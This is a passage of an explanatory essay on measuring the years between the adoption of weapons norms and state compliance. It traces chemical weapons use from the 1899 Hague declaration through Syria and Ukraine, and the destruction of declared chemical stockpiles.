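# How long states take to follow weapons norms: chemical weapons, nuclear tests, landmines, cluster munitions and AI

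## How the gap between a weapons norm and state behaviour is measured

States agreed in 1925 to forbid poison gas in war, and governments were still reporting its use on a battlefield in November 2026. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and none of the three carried out another atmospheric test.

A weapons norm is a shared rule about what states may or may not do with a weapon, whether or not the rule has become law. State behaviour often trails the norm, and the lag is the number of years between them. Six weapons norms have enough history to measure the lag: the bans on using chemical weapons, on possessing them, on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, on all nuclear test explosions, on antipersonnel mines, and on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Governments are now discussing rules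 for the most capable AI systems and for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Because those rules have no record of compliance yet, a forecast of their lag has to rely on the six older norms, and the result depends a good deal on how one counts.

### Where the clock starts

A weapons ban often begins as a political declaration, in which governments announce that a practice ought to end. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that states often choose the word "declaration" to state an aspiration without binding themselves. If negotiations follow, they lead to adoption, when the negotiating states settle the text of a treaty. For adoption, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires the consent of every state that helped to draw up the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds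 of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

The next step is signature. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the interval before then gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can usually accede later, with the same legal effect. The last step is entry into force, which happens once enough states have consented under the treaty's own conditions. Only then do those states become parties, meaning that the treaty legally binds them.

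Years can pass between these steps. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) gives the dates for every treaty in the following table except the 1963 treaty.

| Treaty | Norm | Opened for signature | In force | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | no use of chemical weapons | June 1925 | February 1928 | 2.6 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | August 1963 | October 1963 | 0.2 |
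| Chemical Weapons Convention | no possession of chemical weapons (and no use) | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4.3 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | no nuclear test explosions anywhere | September 1996 | not yet | 30 so far |
| Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention | no antipersonnel mines | December 1997 | March 1999 | 1.2 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | no cluster munitions | December 2008 | August 2010 | 1.7 |

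The measured lag depends on the starting date. If a state laid its last mines in 2001, the lag is four years counted from 1997, when the Mine Ban Treaty was signed, and two years counted from 1999, when it entered into force. A lag counted from entry into force cannot yet be measured for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force although most states ratified it long ago. Counting from a political declaration can start the lag too early, because governments make many speeches and a historian can nearly always find an earlier one.

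The lag is usually measured from the treaty's adoption, because adoption has a single public date for all states and occurs even if the treaty never enters into force. Adoption normally falls in the year the treaty opens for signature or the year before. However, the treaty does not yet bind any state at adoption, and under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally apply to a state's acts before the treaty bound that state. A "breach" here therefore means a departure from the norm, whether or not it was unlawful at the time.

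### Compliance and its limits

The usual definition of compliance comes from the political scientist Oran Young, quoted in Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998). A subject complies when its actual behaviour "conforms to prescribed behavior", and commits a violation when its behaviour "departs significantly" from it. The word "significantly" leaves room for argument, which states use. Simmons observes that agreements often permit several readings of what the parties owe, and that governments are often deliberately ambiguous or slow to act.

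Simmons distinguishes compliance from implementation and effectiveness. Implementation means the domestic laws and regulations that a state passes in order to comply, but these don't guarantee compliance. For example, a parliament can make cluster munitions a crime while the army keeps some in a depot. Effectiveness is the treaty's impact on the problem it addresses. A badly designed treaty can have high compliance and change very little. Weapons treaties are prone to this because most states never had the weapon. Dunworth notes that the vast majority of states have never held stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. These states can comply without changing anything, so their compliance is almost no evidence that a treaty influenced them.

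Compliance is hard to express as a percentage because, as Simmons notes, it is far from clear what the denominator would be. It could be every state, every war, or every day on which a general could have ordered a gas attack but did not. Two researchers with the same facts can choose different denominators, and one can conclude that states mostly obey the rule while the other concludes that it hardly matters.

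The lag needs no denominator because it depends only on the date of the last breach. It measures the slowest state rather than the average, so a single government can prolong it even if every other state follows the norm. It also ignores scale, counting one shell in a given year the same as ten thousand. Nor does it show why states conform. A state may conform because the weapon was useless to it anyway, which is roughly how the realist school of international relations, as Simmons describes it, explains most law-abiding behaviour. The lag therefore tracks "conformity", meaning behaviour that matches the norm for whatever reason, rather than "compliance", which applies only to states with an obligation.

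### The norm life cycle

The best-known account of how norms spread is the three-stage life cycle in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs", people or groups with strong ideas about proper conduct, persuade a first set of governments to accept a norm. In the second, the cascade, other governments follow because they want legitimacy, conformity and esteem, and because states that have already accepted the norm use praise and shame to persuade them. In the third, internalization, the norm becomes so ordinary that officials stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink found that the tipping point between emergence and cascade is rarely reached before about a third of all states have accepted the norm.

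On timing, the account gives an order of events and predicts that adoption will speed up after the tipping point. Its main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a landmine ban grew in a similar way, but within months. About sixty states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and the treaty had about twice as many supporters when it opened for signature that December.

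Finnemore and Sikkink's account gives no dates. They note that scholars have no theory of why tipping occurs and no criteria for predicting when it will, and that many emerging norms never reach that point. They suggest that a treaty's entry into force may serve as a proxy for reaching a critical mass of states. This works tolerably for the mine ban but not for the comprehensive test ban, which cannot enter into force until all 44 named states have ratified it, however many others have done so.

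Counting the states that have accepted a treaty does not show whether their behaviour has changed. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate the existence of a norm from behaviour, because otherwise nobody could test whether norms affect behaviour. Their evidence for a norm is the justifications that governments give. When the United States explained why it had to keep using mines in Korea, for example, it showed that it recognised a norm against them. A norm can therefore spread rapidly among governments while armies go on as before. Acceptances are also easy to misread. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the mine treaty in December 1997, but those states signed it that month, and nearly all of them ratified it later.

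### The measure

The lag is a subtraction:

lag = year of the last confirmed breach − year of adoption

The lag between a norm's adoption and state compliance counts as ended only if at least five years have passed since the last breach. In December 2026, that means a last breach in 2021 or earlier. If no breach follows adoption, the lag is zero. The five-year window is a convention, and four or eight years would also be defensible. With a window of one or two years, every pause between wars would count as compliance. With a window of twenty, the lag for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions could not count as ended before 2028, even if no state had used them since adoption.

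Each norm has two lags, one for the treaty's parties and one for all states. The parties' lag counts only breaches that a state commits while the treaty binds it. The all-states lag counts every state's breaches, so it is always at least as long. The two are kept separate partly because a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, although Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open that a treaty rule may come to bind non-parties as custom. States that don't want a weapon also tend to join early, which makes the parties' compliance look better. The all-states lag matters because civilians in a war zone are harmed whether or not the government bombing them has ratified the treaty. The comprehensive test ban has no parties in the strict sense because it is not in force. For that treaty, the states that have ratified it are counted as parties.

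Some lags have not ended, and these need care. Take five invented bans, seen from 2026.

| Ban | Adopted | Last confirmed breach | Lag in years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 2004 | 4 | ended |
| B | 2000 | 2010 | 10 | ended |
| C | 2000 | 2024, after breaches in most years | at least 24 | running |
| D | 2000 | 2023, after none since 2003 | at least 23 | running again |
| E | 2015 | 2017 | 2 | ended |

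Bans C and D are censored cases, meaning that their lags are unfinished and only a minimum length is known. Ban D is also a relapse, because the forbidden behaviour returned after a quiet period. An observer in 2010 would have recorded its lag as having ended after three years, an underestimate of at least twenty years. Any lag recorded as ended may need a similar correction if the behaviour resumes.

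Averaging only the finished bans, A, B and E, gives (4 + 10 + 2) / 3, or about 5.3 years. Including C and D at their minimum lengths raises the average to 63 / 5, or 12.6 years, which is itself a minimum because C and D may last longer. Leaving out unfinished cases makes the average too low because the slow cases are the ones still unfinished. The median, or middle value, works better. It is 4 years for the finished bans and 10 years for all five, however long C and D eventually last. Survival curves, which medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a study closes, build on the same idea.

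Ban E shows a related problem. A ban adopted in 2015 cannot, in 2026, have a finished lag of more than six years, however badly states behave. Recent norms can contribute only short or unfinished lags, so a set of cases that includes many of them will make states look quick to comply.

### What counts as a breach

For a rule against use, one confirmed use by a state's forces counts as a breach. Use by a rebel group does not count, since these norms address states. Use can be hard to confirm, as a tear gas case in Ukraine shows. Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a gas grenade into a Ukrainian trench in September 2024. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the chemical convention, said that laboratories it had designated found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the scene, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call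 on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The convention forbids such gas as a method of warfare. But the first investigation to tie its use to the Russian military appeared only in November 2026, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), and Ukraine, a party to the war, had conducted it with the OPCW's help. Russia's envoy said the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, while the OPCW said Kyiv's handling of evidence met its standards, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*.

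A workable rule is to count an act as confirmed when the responsible state admits it or an international body establishes it from evidence. Who did it then matters only where the answer changes which population the act is counted in. In Ukraine it does not, because both armies serve parties to the convention and each government accuses the other, so a finding that somebody used CS along that front establishes a breach by a party. The two-year wait for attribution still shows that the most recent years of any record are the least complete, which is one more reason to require five years without a confirmed act.

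Compliance with rules against nuclear testing seems easier to measure because each explosion has a specific date. But what counts as a violation depends on the treaty. An underground test is consistent with the norm set by the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty but violates the one set by the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

Possession is harder to date because it continues over time. A state breaches the norm for as long as it keeps the weapon, so its last breach falls in the year it destroys the last of its stock. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states with declared stocks time to destroy them, so a party can comply with the treaty for years before it conforms to the norm. The mine and cluster munition treaties ban use, production, stockpiling and transfer. For these weapons, the lag is measured by use, which outsiders can confirm far more readily than the contents of a depot.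 Late paperwork, such as an overdue report to a treaty body, breaks what Dunworth calls a secondary obligation and does not count as a breach for any of the six.

Undiscovered breaches make the measured lag too short, because a state can appear to comply while it is still breaking the norm. This bias is weakest for the use of a weapon, which leaves victims and witnesses, and strongest for possession. It also distorts comparisons between norms. Dunworth notes that early arms control treaties had no agreed procedures for verifying that states complied, whereas later ones such as the Chemical Weapons Convention have inspectors. If states break two norms equally often, the one with better verification will show the longer lag, because inspectors find more of the breaches.

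A single doubtful event can change the measured lag. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans, known as the Vela incident, which many analysts took for a secret nuclear test. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* omits it because the list includes only tests that governments or intergovernmental organisations announced or reported. Including it barely changes the total, which Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?* gives as 2,056 without it and 2,057 with it. The lag for all states would also stay the same, because China, which had not joined the 1963 treaty, tested in the atmosphere as late as 1980. But suspicion has fallen mostly on Israel and South Africa, which were both parties to the treaty. If either of them carried out a test, the parties' lag for the atmospheric ban rises from zero to sixteen years.

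## The ban on using chemical weapons

The rule against using gas in war predates gas warfare. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed in 1675 to stop using poisoned bullets. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, a group of states declared that they would not fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, though no army owned such a shell at the time. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed the declaration, arguing that nobody could yet judge how cruel gas shells would be and that it made little sense to forbid them while allowing torpedoes, which could drown several hundred sailors at night. Britain did not join until 1907.

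The declaration covered only projectiles, and it applied only in wars in which every belligerent had accepted it. French soldiers threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, and German guns fired tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders, and the wind carried it into the Allied trenches. German officials could argue that gas from a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September. By 1918 the main armies were firing phosgene and mustard gas in shells, which the declaration did cover, and gas had caused roughly a million casualties, including some 90,000 deaths. The rule had held for about fifteen years, mainly because no state had a gas weapon worth using.

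### What the Geneva Protocol left out

After the First World War, the victors forbade Germany to make or import poison gas. A treaty negotiated in Washington in 1922 would have banned the great powers from using it, but France objected to the treaty's clauses on submarines and it never took effect. At a Geneva conference on the arms trade in 1925, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas, but states without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against states that had one. The delegates instead agreed to ban the use of gas and, at Poland's suggestion, of bacteriological weapons. The resulting Geneva Protocol forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids and materials.

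Much of the Protocol's weakness came from the terms on which states joined. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of others ratified with reservations. The Protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them towards any enemy that used gas first or whose allies did. For these states, the Protocol worked as a promise not to use gas first. Such a promise made sense only if they kept gas to retaliate with, which they could do because the Protocol sets no limit on production or storage. It also provides for no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties.

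The United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until January 1975. Veterans' groups, chemical manufacturers and the army's own Chemical Warfare Service campaigned against it, and its supporters in the Senate withdrew it in 1926 because they lacked the votes. When President Nixon sent it back to the Senate in 1970, the obstacle was the tear gas CS. American forces had used several thousand tonnes of it in Vietnam, and the US government held that the Protocol did not cover it. The UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3 for the opposite reading in 1969, with 36 abstentions. President Ford, who ratified the Protocol, gave up the first use of riot gas in war, apart from a few defensive purposes such as rescuing downed aircrew. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled the matter by forbidding riot-control agents "as a method of warfare".

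### Confirmed uses from Ethiopia to Syria

Spain was still dropping mustard gas on Moroccan rebels when the Geneva Protocol opened for signature. Five other governments used lethal gas on a large scale after it took effect.

| User and place | Years | Main agents | Was the user a party to the Protocol? | Could the target reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia | 1935–36 | mustard gas | yes, since 1928 | no |
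| Japan in China | 1937–45 | irritants, mustard gas, lewisite | no, not until 1970 | barely |
| Egypt in Yemen | 1963–67 | mustard gas, phosgene | yes, since 1928 | no |
| Iraq against Iran and Iraqi Kurds | 1983–88 | mustard gas, tabun, sarin | yes, since 1931 | barely |
| Syria against rebel-held areas | 2013–18 | sarin, chlorine | yes, since 1968 | no |

Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs in Ethiopia from December 1935 and later sprayed the gas over soldiers, villages, cattle and rivers, using several hundred tonnes. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in person in June 1936. The League had already imposed sanctions over the invasion itself, but not on oil, and it lifted them a few weeks after his speech. Italy first defended its use of gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, then denied using it for decades. Its defence ministry admitted the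 attacks in 1996.

According to China, Japan carried out about 2,000 gas attacks that killed around 10,000 people. In 1938 the League's Council passed a resolution recalling that international law condemned toxic gas, but it did little else. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan went on using gas against China. Japan continued on a smaller scale, but did not use gas in the same way against American forces. After the war, the prosecutors at the Tokyo trial dropped the matter.

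During Yemen's civil war, Egypt's air force bombed villages that supported the royalists, and an attack on Kitaf in January 1967 killed well over a hundred people. The International Committee of the Red Cross sent doctors to another village that May and concluded from their evidence that gas had killed people there. Egypt denied the allegations, and the UN did not investigate. Yemen was not yet a party to the Protocol, so Egypt could also have argued that the treaty did not protect the villagers.

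Iraq's attacks on Iran had no such excuse, because both states were parties and were at war with each other. In March 1984, specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed the use of mustard gas and of tabun, the first nerve agent used in battle. The Security Council did not name Iraq in a statement until 1986. Most of its leading members preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, which Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken, and killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people. American officials at first suggested that Iran shared the blame. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 140 tonnes of tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin in the war.

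On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), the political scientist Richard Price called it the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict in about 25 years. Estimates of the dead run from about 300 to more than 1,400. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired it. The United States threatened air strikes but dropped the threat when Syria agreed to join the 1993 convention and hand over its stocks. Syria declared only part of them.

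Syria has used chemical weapons several times since 2014 while a party to the convention, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a summary by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the sarin attack. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and in June 2018 the convention's members voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators found that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical facilities a week after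 that attack.

These inquiries are slow. The investigators took until January 2026 to attribute an attack of 1 October 2016 at Kafr Zeita, in which a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter injured 35 people. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), a further 16 reported incidents in Syria were still under examination.

Two months after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued that it was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides in Syria denied using gas and most governments treated its use as a stigma. The denials are good evidence that the norm existed, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense that norms can be seen in the justifications governments offer. But they are poor evidence about conduct, because the Syrian government went on dropping chlorine for at least four and a half more years.

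### What investigators have confirmed in Ukraine

Until late 2024 no international body had confirmed any use of chemicals in the war in Ukraine. In May 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*, the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated" and said neither government had formally asked it to investigate. Ukraine then requested help under the convention. By March 2026 OPCW teams had made three technical visits, each of which led to a report. Ukraine dates the reports to November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025.

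The riot control agent CS was found each time, and none of the findings rests on a count of attacks. For the November 2024 report, two laboratories working separately found it in a grenade and in soil from a trench in Dnipropetrovsk region, according to Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. The February 2025 report covered three incidents on 2, 12 and 14 October 2024 near two villages in the same region, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025).

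The counts come from Ukraine. Its military had recorded more than 4,600 gas attacks by November 2024, and Ukraine (2025) reported more than 9,905 by June 2025, with 2,591 soldiers seeking medical care. The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, gave a total of more than 12,500 in March 2026. The report that Kyiv circulated in November 2026 lists about 14,000 attacks, and Meduza notes that some 3,000 of them left troops needing medical attention. These totals may not be comparable, since the 2025 figure starts in February 2023 and the others start with the invasion a year earlier. If they are, the pace of attacks has dropped from roughly 750 a month in early 2025 to about 200 a month in 2026.

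These totals also include many attacks in which nobody identified the gas. In one month of autumn 2024 the Ukrainian military recorded 323 attacks, and its chemical-defence branch could identify the agent in only 15 of them, an officer told the Kyiv Independent. Detectors were scarce, and collecting a spent grenade meant walking for kilometres under fire. Ukraine says that the attacks multiplied after Russian forces received a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, at the end of 2023, and that drones drop these grenades to drive soldiers out of shelter. This fits the use of CS, which is well suited to that purpose. CS would also fit the few gas deaths that Ukraine reports, at least three by November 2024, because soldiers who run into the open tend to die from shells and drones.

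The most serious accusation is that Russian troops used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The United States made it in May 2024 (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine war*), and the Kremlin called it baseless. The OPCW confirmed only CS in its first three reports. Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, in turn accused Ukrainian forces of firing chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026 (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). In November Tarabrin called the figure of 14,000 attacks mythical and said that Kyiv's sponsors were hiding Ukraine's own crimes (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО*). No international body has confirmed the Russian accusations either.

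The OPCW's power to name a culprit is in dispute. The UK government says that member states have urged OPCW staff to do so under existing mandates. The OPCW's head replied in March 2026 that the 2018 decision tasked him with identifying perpetrators only in Syria, and that member states would have to decide on any other country case by case. Ukraine's own investigation, with OPCW help, was a way round this limit. So far states have responded with diplomatic and financial measures. Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander (Chemistry World). In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, with 46 votes (UNN, *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*, 2026). The next day 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals (Fenbert, *Over 30 countries demand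 Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, 2026).

### Two quiet periods

Two long periods without a confirmed attack in war separate these episodes, from 1945 to 1963 and from 1988 to 2012. The five-year rule would have counted both as success. An observer applying it in 1950 would have concluded that the lag ended in 1945, 20 years after the Protocol, but Egypt's chemical attacks in 1963 would have disproved that. An observer at the end of 1993 would have concluded that the lag ended in 1988, after 63 years, and that date would have stood for about two decades, until the attacks in Syria.

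The dates of both periods are slightly uncertain. American-led inspectors concluded after 2003 that Iraqi helicopters had dropped sarin on Shia rebels in March 1991, which would shorten the later period by three years. A third gap, between Egypt's last attacks in 1967 and Iraq's first in 1983, is harder to call quiet. In the early years of that gap, American troops were still using the tear gas CS in Vietnam. In the early 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, a charge that most scientists came to doubt.

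Only a window of about 25 years would have avoided both mistakes, but almost no recent treaties are old enough to be measured over that period.

Price expected the non-use of chemical weapons to reinforce itself. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme, he said that the longer states held chemical weapons without using them, the more people believed that nobody should ever use them. Attitudes may well have hardened in this way, and the reaction to Ghouta in 2013 was much sharper than the reaction to Halabja in 1988. But the longer quiet period ended with chemical weapons being used again, just as the shorter one had. In Yemen, as later in Syria, a government that had gas was losing patience with an enemy that did not. The quiet years may simply have lacked a war of that kind in which the government was willing to accept the diplomatic consequences.

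### Why armies in Europe held back from gas in the Second World War

Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but apart from a few small or disputed incidents, none of them used it in battle in Europe. Germany had no general scruple about gas, since the Nazi regime murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, many of them in gas chambers. The restraint applied to armies that could retaliate, and explanations based on deterrence naturally start from that fact.

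The evidence for deterrence is strong. In September 1939 Britain and France promised to respect the Protocol if Germany did, and Germany answered in the same terms. Churchill warned in May 1942 that if Germany gassed Soviet troops, Britain would gas German cities. Germany had nerve agents and the Allies did not, but it did not recognise this decisive advantage. Its chemists had discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, and its factories later made about 12,000 tonnes of it. When Hitler asked in 1943 whether the Allies had such agents too, a director of the chemical firm IG Farben wrongly told him that they probably did.

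Military unreadiness also discouraged the use of gas. Gas contaminates ground that attackers then have to cross, so it suited trench warfare better than the fast campaigns of 1939 to 1941. The German army moved much of its artillery and supplies by horse, and horses are hard to protect from gas. British stocks were small when war broke out, and military staffs on both sides tended to assume that the enemy was better prepared.

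Deterrence does not easily explain why Germany held back from using gas even when it had little reason to fear retaliation. It did not gas the Polish army in 1939 or the British troops crowded on the beaches at Dunkirk, and it did not use its nerve agents in 1945, when the regime had little left to lose. Fear of retaliation should also have protected cities from bombing, but it failed to do so within about a year. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence as usually understood cannot by itself explain the non-use of chemical or nuclear weapons, and that norms must be part of the explanation. In Price's account, decades of treaties had set gas apart from other weapons, so that using it required a political decision at the top and marked a state as uncivilised. This helps explain why Italy and Japan felt freer to use gas against Ethiopians and Chinese, whom their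 leaders did not regard as equals.

The British files fit this view poorly. In the summer of 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed, which would have broken the Protocol by using gas first. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study drenching German cities with gas and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against the plan because it would bring retaliation and would not be decisive. The prohibition played little part in their answer.

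Deterrence and unreadiness explain most of the restraint over gas in Europe between 1939 and 1945. The table of earlier and later users supports this, since all five attacked people who could not reply in kind, or could barely do so. A taboo alone would not explain that pattern. Deterrence, however, does not explain why the list is so short. The United States had gas in Korea in 1950 and its enemies had little to answer with, yet it did not use any against them in the field. The 1925 Protocol also caused some of the unreadiness, because armies neglected gas between the wars partly as a result of their governments having signed it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine warfare and city bombing, and traced the difference in restraint to the habits of military organisations. The war does not support the simple claim that the Protocol stopped gas warfare in Europe.

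### The lag

Under the definitions used here, the last confirmed breach is the use of CS, a tear gas, which OPCW laboratories found in samples from Ukraine in the autumn of 2024. The lag is therefore at least 99 years from the Protocol and at least 125 years from the Hague declaration, and it has not ended. It is the same for the parties as for all states, since Russia and Ukraine are both parties. These figures depend heavily on counting tear gas.

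| What counts as a breach | Last confirmed breach | Years from 1899 | Years from 1925 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gas, in any war | 2024, Ukraine | at least 125 | at least 99 | running |
| Any gas except riot-control agents, in any war | 2018, Douma | 119 | 93 | ended |
| Any gas except riot-control agents, in wars between parties to the Protocol | 1988, Iraq against Iran | 89 | 63 | ended |

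The bottom row is closest to what states promised one another in 1925, and the top row is closest to what they promise now. Even in the bottom row, the lag is over sixty years. Leaving tear gas out altogether would be odd, since the 1993 convention names it and armies in the First World War moved from irritants to lethal gas within months.

These figures exclude poisonings outside war because the norm concerns warfare, but such poisonings still breach the 1993 convention. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. The OPCW's head responded that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon.

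The middle row is the least certain. One of the Syrian incidents still before the OPCW dates from May 2019, and confirming it would add a year to the lag. The OPCW has also received accusations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, but its head said in March 2026 that no state had yet made a sufficiently substantiated request to act on them and that he could not start an inquiry himself. A confirmed recent attack in Sudan, or confirmed use of chloropicrin in Ukraine, would also lengthen the lag.

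## The destruction of chemical weapon stockpiles

The Geneva Protocol had left stocks of gas legal, and by the 1970s and 1980s an estimated 25 states were developing chemical weapons, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the weapons themselves as well as their use. States take much longer to follow the ban on the weapons, because they have to take apart the shells and destroy the contents, whereas an army can stop using gas as soon as its commanders stop ordering it.

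### What the convention added

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. In 1980 the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, set up a working group, which from 1984 kept a provisional "rolling text", updated every year, according to a history sheet by the OPCW (2020). The United States proposed a draft in 1984, and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran made the talks more urgent in the late 1980s, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The Conference adopted the text on 3 September 1992. UNODA counts 12 years of negotiation, while ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, counts nearly 20.

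The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within two days. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification. Of the two states with the largest stockpiles, the United States ratified four days before that date and Russia about six months after it.

Parties may not develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. The definition of a chemical weapon includes the precursors used to make an agent, and empty bombs and shells designed to carry one. Each party must declare what it owns. Under the OPCW's *Article IV*, which covers destruction, it must then let inspectors check the stock on site and may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. Destruction had to start within two years of the state joining and finish by 29 April 2007, ten years after the convention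 entered into force. The owner pays for the work and normally for the inspectors too. A state that joined after 2007 must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", at a pace set by the OPCW's executive council.

Routine inspections cover the sites that a state has declared, along with chemical plants whose products could serve as weapons. By late 2012 inspectors had made more than 4,680 visits to 195 weapons sites and 1,103 industrial sites, according to *Train Wreck* (Koplow 2013), a law article on the missed deadlines. The convention also provides for challenge inspections, in which one party can have the OPCW search any place in another party's territory, declared or not, at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the search. No state had requested one by 2020, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against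 Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden 2020). Inspectors have therefore spent almost all their effort checking what governments told them.

### 72,000 tonnes

Eight states declared stocks: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, according to Asada (2014), in *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Together they held well over nine tenths of the total.

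By the 2007 deadline, states had destroyed only about a quarter of their declared stocks, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011). The convention allowed extensions of up to five years, and in December 2006 the member states granted Russia and the United States the full five. The table omits Iraq and Syria, which joined after 2007, because the general deadline never applied to them.

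| State | Final deadline | Finished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | April 2007 | July 2007 | under 3 months late |
| South Korea | December 2008 | July 2008 | on time |
| India | April 2009 | March 2009 | on time |
| Russia | April 2012 | September 2017 | 5.4 years late |
| Libya | April 2012 | by January 2018 | over 5 years late |
| United States | April 2012 | July 2023 | 11.2 years late |

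By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its stock and Russia 60 per cent, and neither could finish by the April 2012 deadline. Koplow concluded that both would be in "material breach", a violation serious enough that other parties may suspend their own obligations, though he found no bad faith or deception by either. He wanted the United States to admit the breach openly and accept the consequences.

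The other members preferred to manage the delays. According to Asada, they found no workable way to change the deadline, which is set in the body of the treaty, and they also decided against using the treaty's article on formal sanctions. In December 2011 they passed a decision that required the late states to name a completion date, report regularly and accept visits, but did not call any state a violator. Iran objected and asked for a formal finding of non-compliance, a report to the UN and a tight new deadline.

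The mild approach seems to have worked, since both countries kept destroying weapons until none of the declared ones remained. The plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last American munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. Inspectors saw 72,304 tonnes destroyed between 1997 and 2023 (OPCW, 2023), or about 2,800 tonnes a year. Meeting the original deadline would have required more than 7,000 tonnes a year.

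### Why a willing state took until 2023

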